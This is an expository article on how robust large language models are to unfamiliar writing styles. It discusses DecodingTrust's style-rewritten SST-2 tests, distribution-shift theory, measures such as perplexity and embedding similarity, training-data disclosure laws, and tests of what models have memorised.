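# Robustness of large language models to unfamiliar writing styles

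## How language models learn from text, and why writing style could matter

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write, translate, summarise or sort other text. People write to these models in many styles. A tweet and a newspaper article about the same event, for example, can differ in words, grammar and tone. A model is robust to style to the extent that its answers stay correct when the style of the input changes but the content does not.

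Ahmad, Mukuntha and colleagues (2020), in *Tweet to News Conversion*, collected tweets about disasters together with news versions of the same information. One tweet, about an attack on a school in Pakistan, reads "update: #peshawarattack over, all hostage-takers dead - police." The news version opens by naming the police as its source and continues, "the Peshawar attack is over as all six hostage-takers are dead." Suppose an emergency desk uses a model to sort messages into "attack under way" and "attack over". Both sentences belong under "attack over", but the model might not put both there.

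The news sentence replaces the hashtag with ordinary words, adds the missing verbs and article, and begins with the police. It also adds the word "six", which comes from another tweet in the same batch, so this rewrite changed the content a little as well as the style. Ahmad and colleagues point out that changing a few words, such as "good" to "bad", can be enough to reverse the sentiment of a sentence. But a tweet differs from a news sentence throughout, and they think nobody can write down rules for the difference.

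### What a model learns from

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, they train it on an immense number of texts from across the internet, commonly by having it predict each word from the words before it. The model estimates $P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$, the probability of word $t$ given all the earlier ones. When the estimate is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it.

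Language models learn writing styles from the examples in their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry can recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them. When the training data contains little text in a style, the algorithm has few occasions to correct the model's mistakes in that style. The same report lists weaker performance in languages that are less common in the training data among the current limits of these systems. This suggests that models may also perform worse in less common styles, but it gives little indication of how much worse, since Shakespeare's English shares most of its words with modern English, unlike a foreign language.

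After pretraining, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen datasets. In one form of this training, called instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, so that the model learns to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. Instruction data can come from a narrow source. For example, the data for Alpaca, a small open model from 2023, came from prompting OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A style that is common in the pretraining text can therefore be nearly absent from the instructions.

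The mix of texts from all these stages is the model's training distribution. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the texts of a stated reference distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs markedly from them. The reference must be stated because a tweet is in-distribution for a model trained on social media but OOD for one trained on court judgments. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes OOD failure as failure on inputs, environments or tasks "not encountered during training". Taken literally, that would cover almost every new sentence, so the definition here is based on resemblance.

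### Why the right answer should not depend on style

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, put the expectation in mathematical form. They divide an input $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, which bear on the correct label $y$, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, which do not. In a film review, words of praise or blame are semantic and the genre of the film is background. The background is equally common under every label, and the semantic features are not:

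$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

If the two sets of features are also independent of each other, the probability of a label given the text reduces to

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

and the background has dropped out. So far as style is background, an ideal classifier would ignore it.

Real classifiers learn from finite samples, so they can pick up coincidental patterns. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) introduced an earlier benchmark for shifts in writing style, topic and vocabulary. According to the paper, pretrained models can rely heavily on spurious cues, which are features that happen to go with a label in the training data but are less likely to appear in out-of-distribution examples. For instance, if most of the angry reviews in a training set were in capitals, a model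 could do well on that set by linking capitals to anger, but an angry review rewritten in lower case would then mislead it.

Arora, Huang and He accept, however, that background and semantic features often shift together. Their example of a background shift is a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" express praise in both. Someone who rewrites a review as scripture will probably replace the words of praise too, which shifts the semantic features as well. A model then needs to know the older vocabulary of praise to get the answer right.

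### The task: film reviews, positive or negative

Most of these tests use classification because its answers can be checked. In zero-shot classification, the user gives the model a text and an instruction to choose one label from a fixed set, with no solved examples. Few-shot classification adds a few solved examples to the prompt. Accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly.

The usual material is SST-2, the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) describes the treebank as a set of 11,855 one-sentence film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. At least three people labelled each sentence, and each phrase within it, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. To get two labels, researchers merge the two negative grades and the two positive ones and drop the neutral sentences. *Assessing State-of-the-Art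 Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) gives the resulting split: 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development (checking a model while building it) and 1,821 for testing. That leaves out about 2,240 neutral sentences. The omission matters for rewriting because if a rewrite removes the opinion from a mild review, neither remaining label is right. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included SST-2 in *GLUE*, a widely used collection of nine language-understanding tasks, and scored it by accuracy.

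Researchers used to train a classifier on one dataset, such as SST-2, and test it on another, such as restaurant reviews. Anyone could look up the training distribution. They can't do this when a web-trained model is used zero-shot, which is the first reason to use rewritten test sets.

### The DecodingTrust argument

In June 2023 Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, examined GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, among them toxicity, privacy and fairness. Another of the eight was OOD robustness, and its opening experiment concerns style. Spelled out, the reasoning behind that experiment is this:

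1. Some input styles may lie outside the texts that developers used for pretraining or instruction tuning.
2. Outsiders cannot inspect the web-scale training data, so they can hardly assume anything about its coverage of common styles.
3. Existing datasets are therefore unsuitable for testing the models directly.
4. Evaluators should instead synthesise test sets by transforming existing text into a range of styles. A robust model should perform consistently well on all of them.

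When we don't know what a model's training data covers, its accuracy on an existing dataset is hard to attribute to writing style. Suppose a tester uses a published collection of labelled tweets. If the model does well, the tweets may have been in its training data, a problem known as contamination. If it does badly, the tweets may be harder than the film reviews, or about less familiar things. Even two sets of film reviews can differ in more than style. SST-2 has single sentences, while IMDB, another common set, has reviews of a different length. Rewriting the examples in an existing dataset avoids much of this problem. The tester changes the wording but keeps the same opinions and correct labels, so a fall in accuracy must come from the rewriting, either because the style is hard for the model or because the rewrite damaged the meaning. The new wording is also unlikely to be in the training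 data.

The fourth step, however, does not show whether the training data covers a style, because a new sentence can be written in a familiar style. Wang and colleagues sort their styles by assumed coverage. They regard tweets as less OOD because the internet is full of them, and Shakespeare, the Bible and romantic poetry as OOD because the sources are limited and far from modern usage. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses romantic poetry as its example of what a model can learn. The conference version of the paper is suitably careful, describing "uncommon text styles" that "may fall outside" the training or instruction-tuning distribution. The test can show how a model copes with styles that are uncommon today, but not whether those styles are OOD for that model.

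Researchers can be certain on that point if they control the training data themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which also counts language style as a form of OOD, repeats the complaint that true OOD datasets are hard to define for massively pretrained models. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories are presumably free of typing errors, so typos are new to the model. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of words. The result is limited to a toy model and typing errors, which are very different from a commercial chatbot and the Book of Psalms.

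The baseline is open to a similar doubt. DecodingTrust uses the 872 development sentences of SST-2 as its in-distribution base, and these had been public for years by 2023. If a model's training data contained them with their labels, its accuracy on the originals would be too high, and the drop on the rewritten versions would overstate the effect of style.

The expected outcome in the fourth step requires a model to be both accurate and consistent across styles. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that guesses at random between two answers is right about half the time in every style.

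### What the style set contains

Wang and colleagues illustrate style transformation with "tweet → news", citing Arora, Huang and He, whose own example goes from news to tweets. The DecodingTrust set contains no news reports, however, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model will handle news reports and tweets equally well. Paraphrasing software rewrote the set's film-review sentences as tweets, Shakespearean English, Bible English and romantic poetry. Simpler versions change individual words, either by adding misspellings and extra spaces or by making replacements such as "doth" for "do". This limitation matters in practice because *aiXamine* (2025), a service that scores language models for safety and security, uses the DecodingTrust styles in its own out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

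Wang and colleagues deliberately kept their test set in English and varied its vocabulary, syntax and tone. They find translation tests insufficient, though they grant that a rare language resembles a rare style. A translator from English into Chinese aims at fluent modern Chinese and has no reason to imitate Classical Chinese, so a translation test puts little weight on style.

### Inputs chosen to fool a model, and facts it cannot have learned

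Adversarial input is text that someone has altered to make a model fail. In one DecodingTrust example, an attacker changes "experienced" to "skilled" in a sentence, and GPT-4's judgement of its sentiment flips to the wrong answer. Neither word is unusual in style, but the attacker searched for a swap that would cause an error. Wang and colleagues built a larger set of such sentences by running attack programs against three smaller open models, changing words to alter the models' predictions while keeping the meaning, and then tested the sentences on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Style-rewriting software, by contrast, paraphrases every sentence without regard to the model's answer. Accuracy on a style set therefore measures average performance on unfamiliar writing, whereas accuracy under attack measures performance against an opponent.

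The prompts in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) make a similar division, describing adversarial input as containing malicious noise meant to deceive, and OOD input as containing expressions, contexts or styles far from "standard language or known contexts". The text alone does not always show which kind an input is. DecodingTrust includes misspellings both among its attacks, where a program selects the damaging ones, and among its style changes, where they are ordinary noise. An attacker can also choose an odd style on purpose, a use of OOD inputs that *aiXamine* warns about. Readers of a test report therefore need to know how the evaluators chose the inputs, and in particular whether they kept only those that caused errors.

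DecodingTrust also includes questions about events after training in its tests of OOD robustness, but these test a model's knowledge rather than its handling of style. Wang and colleagues used 855 news questions from 2020 as in-distribution knowledge and 263 from January to March 2023 as OOD, since GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. The questions were in ordinary language, but the model lacked the facts to answer the 2023 ones. A model in that position should decline to answer, whereas a model given a film review in biblical English has all the information it needs, so "I don't know" is a failure. A score averaged over both kinds of test would therefore treat declining to answer as correct in some cases and wrong in others.

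## Deciding which styles count as out-of-distribution

To decide which writing styles count as unfamiliar to a model, testers have to judge whether a new style leaves the correct answer unchanged and which body of text to compare the style with.

### Background shift and semantic shift

The division of an input into background features, which do not bear on the label, and semantic features, which do, yields a definition of a style shift. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a background shift is a change in the distribution of the background features, and a semantic shift is a change in that of the semantic ones. A pure style shift changes the background alone:

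$$p_{\text{train}}(\phi_b(x)) \neq p_{\text{test}}(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(\phi_s(x)) = p_{\text{test}}(\phi_s(x))$$

Background includes a text's length and subject as well as its style. The subject changes, for example, in the paper's move from IMDB film reviews to GoodReads book reviews. The paper's example of a semantic shift is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. The request may be in ordinary English, but it belongs to a class that is new to the system.

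Arora, Huang and He count a move from news to tweets as a background shift too. This seems right for sorting texts by topic, because a story about a flood is about a flood in either form. It is doubtful for sentiment, because a news report does not normally carry the reporter's own verdict on a film. A reporter rewriting the tweet "two hours of my life gone, avoid" would have to attribute the opinion ("One viewer called the film a waste of two hours") or keep to the facts ("The film runs for two hours"). The attributed version is still negative if the task is to classify the opinion in the text, but not if it is to classify the writer's attitude. The factual version is neutral, and SST-2 has no neutral label.

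*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a register arises from its situation, such as the purpose of a text and its audience, and that some features are frequent because the situation demands them. News reporting, for example, demands reserve. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorts web pages by type, puts journalists' reports on current events in one category, editorials in another, and personal blogs, where people relate their experiences and opinions, in a third. If strong opinions are scarcer in news than in tweets, the news style is evidence about the label, and the assumption $p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$ fails.

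Single words can cause the same problem. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, mentions that a word that used to signal negative sentiment can become slang for something positive. Someone who rewrites "that film was sick" in formal English must first decide whether "sick" is praise or criticism, and a wrong guess reverses the label. Whether moving from tweets to news counts as a style shift therefore depends on the task as well as on the two styles.

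### Three reference distributions

A style is out-of-distribution only relative to some collection of texts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review that classifies generalisation experiments, calls the distributions being compared the "locus" of the shift. The shift may be between pretraining and test data, for example, or between pretraining and fine-tuning data (the texts used in a later, narrower round of training). Each comparison tests something different about the model. For a chat model that sorts film reviews, three collections of texts are relevant.

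One test is whether the pretraining text gave the model much chance to learn the style. This is hard to determine for models trained on web-scale text, where the boundary between inside and outside "became blurry", according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of OOD datasets in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, but concede that it is "ambiguous which datasets are indeed OOD to LLMs". The only texts they regard as confirmed OOD are those that appeared after the developers stopped collecting data. That helps with questions about recent events but not much with style, since new texts, such as recent tweets, are often written in styles the model has already seen.

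The same change can also be large for one model and small for another. *At the Edge of Understanding* measures this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few components. The resulting "energy score" rises when the rebuilding goes badly or needs components that are rare in the training data. For the small model trained only on clean children's stories, heavy typing errors pushed the scores well away from those of clean text. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was pretrained on a broad corpus, the two sets of scores overlapped more. The paper attributes this to Llama probably having seen many typos already.

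A style is outside the **instruction-tuning text** if that text includes few or no requests to work on passages in that style. For example, the pretraining text of a model trained on the web almost certainly includes the King James Bible, the 1611 English translation. But the model's instruction-tuning text probably includes few requests to classify the sentiment of a passage in King James English, and SST-2, the task's own data, contains no film reviews written in it.

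A style can be judged out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the task's own data. A classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 learned the task from those texts, but for a model used zero-shot they are only a baseline for comparison. DecodingTrust (Wang et al.) uses both this reference and the model's training data. It motivates the experiment by referring to the training and instruction-tuning distributions, but it describes the rewritten sentences as OOD "with respect to the input distribution", which here means SST-2. The second claim is safe because a tweet and a psalm both look unlike a sentence from a professional film review, but it does not establish that GPT-4 had seen little text in either style.

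Wang and colleagues say their sentence-level styles may fall outside the data used to train and fine-tune models, but the later *aiXamine* describes them as doing so. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* explicitly lists the out-of-distribution status of its own test sets as an assumption, so readers can treat its results as conditional on it.

### Are Shakespeare and the Bible out-of-distribution?

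Wang and colleagues rank tweets as less out-of-distribution than Shakespearean, biblical and romantic-poetry styles because a model could have learned from more text in the style of tweets, and because that style is closer to modern usage.

Their comparison of rare styles with low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, fits the point about amount, but Shakespeare and the Bible are poor matches for a low-resource language. The original works are few, yet they are among the most copied texts in English. Websites reproduce them whole, and sermons, study guides and greetings cards quote them. Models have memorised passages of Shakespeare, as the next section describes. By amount of text alone, the style of Genesis could be less out-of-distribution for a model than the styles of many kinds of tweet.

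The number of copies of a text may matter less than it seems, since developers often remove duplicates before training. Following what they call best practice, Wettig and colleagues filtered and deduplicated their corpus, which cut it from 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 200 billion. A thousand copies of *Hamlet* might then be reduced to a few, though quotations inside other pages would be more likely to survive.

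A stronger reply is that memorising a text differs from handling its style on a new subject. A model could complete "The Lord is my shepherd" from memory and still classify this favourable film review as negative: "Verily the second act did try my patience, yet my cup runneth over." To classify it correctly, the model has to recognise "my cup runneth over" as an expression of contentment, apply it to the film and give it more weight than the complaint.

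Such combinations may be rare even when their parts are common. Wettig and colleagues labelled web pages with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as news article, user review or tutorial, which makes 576 possible pairs. The two labels turned out to be nearly independent. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 when one label says nothing about the other and 1 when each determines the other, was about 0.10. Under full independence, the share of a pair is the product of the two shares:

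$$p(\text{topic}, \text{format}) = p(\text{topic})\,p(\text{format})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one document in a thousand were in biblical English and one in a thousand were about a film. If the two were independent, one document in a million would be about a film and in biblical English. The true figure would presumably be lower, because people who write in biblical English mostly write about religion. But tweets about films are plentiful, so DecodingTrust's ranking of tweets as the more familiar style is plausible for film reviews, even if "limited sources" is a weak reason for it.

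*At the Edge of Understanding* also provides some direct evidence on distance from modern language. It reports energy scores for Shakespeare and for a collection of more modern English poems, again using the small model trained only on children's stories. The average was 527.9 for the training stories, 558.0 for the poems and 600.4 for Shakespeare, which puts Shakespeare furthest from the training stories. However, the model had seen neither the plays nor the poems, so the result does not show how far repeated exposure would close the gap. Shakespeare also differs from children's stories in subject, and the score does not separate subject from style.

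The objection therefore holds against the claim that these styles are missing from the training data, which is very unlikely to be true. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a film review in biblical English is an unusual input. A test report that makes only the narrower claim is easier to defend, and the test is still worth running because a robust model ought to handle unusual combinations of familiar parts.

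### Perplexity

Since a plain yes or no is so hard to defend, testers can use graded measures of how far one text or dataset is from another. The most common is perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Dividing by $T$ matters because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added word, so a long review would otherwise look stranger than a short one. (The formula in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* omits the minus sign, so there a low score marks a text as OOD.)

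The calculation requires access to a model's word probabilities, so testers often use an open model in place of the closed one they care about. The choice of model also determines which text the distance is measured from. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 roughly measures distance from SST-2, while an open model without fine-tuning measures distance from its own pretraining text, which may differ from the closed model's.

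Perplexity can clearly separate two datasets even when a classifier is about as accurate on both. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned the small open model GPT-2 on SST-2 and used its perplexity to detect texts from other datasets. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen OOD text has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so guessing would score 50%. Perplexity scored 97.9% for IMDB film reviews and 98.7% for Yelp business reviews. Yet a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2, 92.0% on IMDB and 94.4% on Yelp.

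Perplexity can also miss a shift altogether. In another of their experiments, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the altered examples had the phrase "and true is true" added five times. The AUROC for detecting them was 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Language models predict repetition easily, so the altered examples tended to have lower perplexity than the unaltered ones. A spelling error in a single word also went undetected, with an AUROC of 43.9%. The King James Bible is repetitive and has many famous verses, which a web-trained model may have memorized. Low perplexity on a biblical passage would therefore be weak evidence that the model can handle a film review written in biblical style.

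### Embedding similarity and the BOSS protocol

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yuan and colleagues use embeddings to choose the datasets in their benchmark, BOSS. They were dissatisfied with earlier benchmarks, whose makers had often picked datasets for their popularity. Their protocol has three requirements:

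1. The in-distribution dataset should be large and diverse.
2. The OOD datasets should come from different sources and have low semantic similarity to the in-distribution one.
3. The shift should be hard, so among the remaining candidates they prefer the dataset on which a model trained on the in-distribution data loses most accuracy.

For sentiment, they began with seven datasets and chose Amazon reviews as the in-distribution dataset, partly because the reviews cover 29 product categories. To compare two datasets, they embedded every text with a model called SimCSE, averaged the embeddings within each dataset, and took the cosine similarity of the two averages, scaled so that identical datasets score 100. They then trained a model on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all the datasets. It was 90.94% accurate on the Amazon reviews.

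| Dataset | Material | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp | business reviews | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| SST | single sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 |

Low similarity is a reasonable warning that accuracy may drop, but it predicts accuracy poorly. DynaSent is the second most similar dataset and the hardest, while IMDb is much less similar and very easy. Without DynaSent, which was built partly to defeat models, accuracy does fall roughly in line with similarity. Even that pattern needs care, because DSC and IMDb contain no neutral reviews, so models don't have to distinguish them from positive and negative ones.

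A more basic problem for writing style is that embeddings tend to follow the subject of a text. Wettig and colleagues used an algorithm to group web pages by their embeddings, then compared the groups with their own topic and format labels. The normalised mutual information was about 0.46 with topic and only 0.13 with format. A faithful style transformation keeps the subject fixed, so an embedding-based measure may register little change in the texts a style test uses.

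The result also depends on how the embedding is made. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) tried to tell IMDb reviews from SST-2 sentences using a model fine-tuned on SST-2. With the usual embedding, a single vector from the model's last layer, the AUROC was 69.86%. Averaging the vectors for all words across all layers raised it to 97.57%. Fine-tuning had shaped the last-layer vector for judging sentiment, which may have removed much of the information about how a text was written. SimCSE gives these two film-review collections a similarity of 84.62, and Yuan and colleagues cite them as a pair too alike for a proper OOD test, yet perplexity separates them almost perfectly. Both results can hold because the collections share a subject but differ in form. An SST sentence averages about 19 words and an IMDb review about 230.

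The protocol's third requirement calls for caution. If testers select datasets because a model does badly on them, the benchmark can still rank models, but its average accuracy drop cannot be used to estimate how much an ordinary change of style lowers accuracy.

### Classifiers and feature counts

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell two styles apart and see how well it does. Arora, Huang and He did this with a simple statistical model based only on which words a text contains. They trained it on 80% of the mixed texts and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was at least 99.8% for every pairing of SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, and 98.4% for the spelling errors that perplexity had missed.

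This sensitivity is also the method's weakness, because a classifier will use any clue that separates the two samples, including the word "book", the length of the text or a phrase that the rewriting program often produces. If every pair scores close to 100%, the scores can't be used to rank the styles. The classifier also only compares two samples of text, so even a perfect score is no evidence of what a language model was trained on.

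Counting grammatical features makes it easier to see what has changed. Nieth and colleagues developed their method to compare machine-written and human-written text, but it could also compare two styles. A program counts 67 features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and nouns formed from verbs. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures the distance between the two collections $P$ and $Q$:

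$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are feature counts of texts from $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are feature counts of texts from $Q$, and $k$ scores how similar two sets of counts are. The distance is large when texts resemble others in their own collection more than texts in the other collection. Nieth and colleagues also measured the distance between two samples of human texts from the same register, which shows how much variation to expect by chance. A style comparison would benefit from the same baseline. Single film-review sentences are too short for this method, because the counts become stable only in texts of about 400 tokens, so a tester would have to join many sentences together.

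Different measures can disagree about the same texts. *At the Edge of Understanding* compares its energy score with two older measures, entropy and Mahalanobis distance. Entropy reflects how uncertain the model's predictions are. Mahalanobis distance is how far a text's internal representation lies from the average of the training data, adjusted for the spread of that data. With typos in 20% of the words, the correlations between the three measures ranged from -0.07 to 0.09, which is practically no agreement. With typos in 80% of the words, they rose to between 0.37 and 0.66. The choice of measure therefore matters most for mild shifts, and a tester who ranks styles by distance should check the ranking with a second measure.

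### Five styles compared

The table below applies these distinctions to a general chat model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The entries for pretraining and instruction tuning are informed guesses, because nobody outside the developer can confirm them.

Two of the styles, clinical notes and second-language English, need some explanation. Hospitals keep clinical notes private, so the open web probably has few real ones. The notes are also full of abbreviations, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* suggests that language models are robust to mild shifts but can degrade abruptly on highly specialised jargon. Second-language English is common online, but developers may filter some of it out. Wettig and colleagues, for example, tested a filter that keeps the pages most similar to a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, and a learner's English would probably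 score low on it.

| Style | Pretraining text | Instruction-tuning text | SST-2 | Could the style change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | Inside; abundant online | Probably inside, since public datasets of labelled tweets exist | Outside | Sometimes. Slang, irony or a hashtag may carry the verdict. |
| News report | Inside; abundant online | Probably inside, for instance as articles to summarise | Outside | Often. Reporters attribute opinions or leave them out. |
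| King James English | Inside as old text; rare for modern subjects | Probably outside | Outside | Sometimes. Older words of praise and blame can mislead: "awful" once meant awe-inspiring. |
| Clinical note | Probably sparse | Uncertain; depends on whether the developer used medical data | Outside | Often. Notes record findings more than feelings, and a "negative" test is usually good news. |
| Second-language English | Inside, though filters may thin it out | Uncertain; likely if the data include real users' requests | Mostly outside | Seldom, unless the error falls on a negation or a word of opinion, as in "I was boring" for "I was bored". |

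## Finding out which styles a model was trained on

Outsiders usually cannot look up how many tweets, psalms or clinical notes a commercial model was trained on. They can narrow down the answer using developers' disclosures, searches of public text collections and tests of what the model has memorized. The strongest evidence comes from smaller models whose developers chose the training text themselves.

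### Why coverage is hard to know

Most companies that sell language models keep their training text secret. Even a researcher with access to it would have trouble finding a rare style. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a style that accounts for one token in a million comes to 10 million tokens, about ten times the length of the King James Bible. But a researcher who read 10,000 random pages would almost certainly miss it.

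A program could search every page, but it would have to infer the style from the text because web pages aren't labelled by style. If the style is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the results wrong. Suppose one page in a million is in biblical English, and a classifier finds all of these but also flags one in a thousand of the other pages by mistake. It would flag about a thousand other pages for every page in biblical English.

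Developers also change the text before they train on it. Quality filters can reduce the amount of text in a given style, as with the learner's English in the previous section. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite pages in set styles, such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format, and trained on both the originals and the rewrites. The training data could therefore include a forum post full of slang alongside a version in encyclopedic prose. Data for later tuning are even harder to trace because they may include users' conversations, commissioned examples and the output of other models.

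### What developers have to disclose

The documentation that companies release with their models is a good place to start, though it often contains few details. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google described the training data of their 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, only very briefly.

The European Union now requires more. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the training content on an official form. The form is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which calls it a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The summary must cover all stages of training, including fine-tuning. These are the entries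 that bear on style:

| Entry | What the developer must give | What a tester can learn about style |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | Almost nothing; the middle range spans a factor of 10,000 |
| Types of content | A general description, such as fiction, press publications or social media comments | That a broad kind of text is present, but not how much |
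| Public datasets | The name of each text dataset that exceeds 3% of all the public text used | Which collections to download and search |
| Scraped websites | The types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Hints, where a site has a typical style |
| Licensed text | Whether there is any | Almost nothing |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | That chat messages or e-mails may be present |
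| Machine-written text | Which models wrote it | Nothing about its amount or style |

The European Commission states that developers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". The form's section on removing content covers illegal material but not selection meant to make a model more capable, so developers need not report a filter there that discards learner's English. If the list of domains includes a Bible website, the developer scraped that site. A missing site may still have been used, because it may have fallen below the cut-off or its pages may have come from a public dataset such as Common Crawl, which belongs under a different entry.

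Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the documents were still hard to find then; OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Better compliance will not solve the tester's problem, however. Maynard compared the filed summaries side by side and concludes that the form itself lets each one reveal little.

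California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, including the types of data and whether the developer cleaned or modified them (Jones Day, *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, 2025). PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to do the same. Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, notes that the law sets no specific penalty for breaking it.

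Neither law requires developers to publish what share of their training text is in each style. Developers may do so voluntarily, but a tester who needs to know whether a model was trained on much biblical English has to use other sources.

### Searching open text collections

Some research groups publish their full training text, which testers can use as a stand-in for the secret training text of commercial models. Special tools such as Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues released in 2024, can search collections of this size. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last, even among trillions of tokens.

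Counting a phrase doesn't show how much text is written in a particular style. A search for "doth" will find Shakespeare's plays, but also essays about Shakespeare and jokes that imitate him. A tester interested in film reviews in biblical English could search for pages that contain both "verily" and "movie", then read a sample to estimate roughly how rare the combination is. This would miss reviews that don't contain both words. The web-page format labels of Wettig and colleagues don't depend on single words, but they are much broader than a style like King James English.

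The larger uncertainty is whether the stand-in resembles the secret corpus. Commercial developers probably use many of the same public web pages, so a style common in open collections was probably available to them too. But they may have filtered it out, or bought a lot of text in a style that is rare on the open web.

This doubt disappears if the model under test was trained on the open corpus. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace (2025) shows passages in that text that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. A tester who includes an OLMo model in a style test can at least check what that model was trained on.

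### Testing what a model has memorised

A model that can recite a text has very probably seen it in training. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used this idea to compare Shakespeare's sonnets with the ghazals (poems made of couplets) of Hafez and Saadi, two classical Persian poets whom Iranians often quote in conversation. They gave each model the poet's name and one line, with web search switched off, and asked for the next line. They accepted answers that differed from the original in at most about a fifth of the characters.

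The table shows the percentage of lines that each model completed. The tests used 350 pairs of lines from Shakespeare, 438 couplets from Hafez and 498 from Saadi. To save money, the researchers ran only three models on Saadi.

| Model | Shakespeare | Hafez | Saadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3 | 3.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
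| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |

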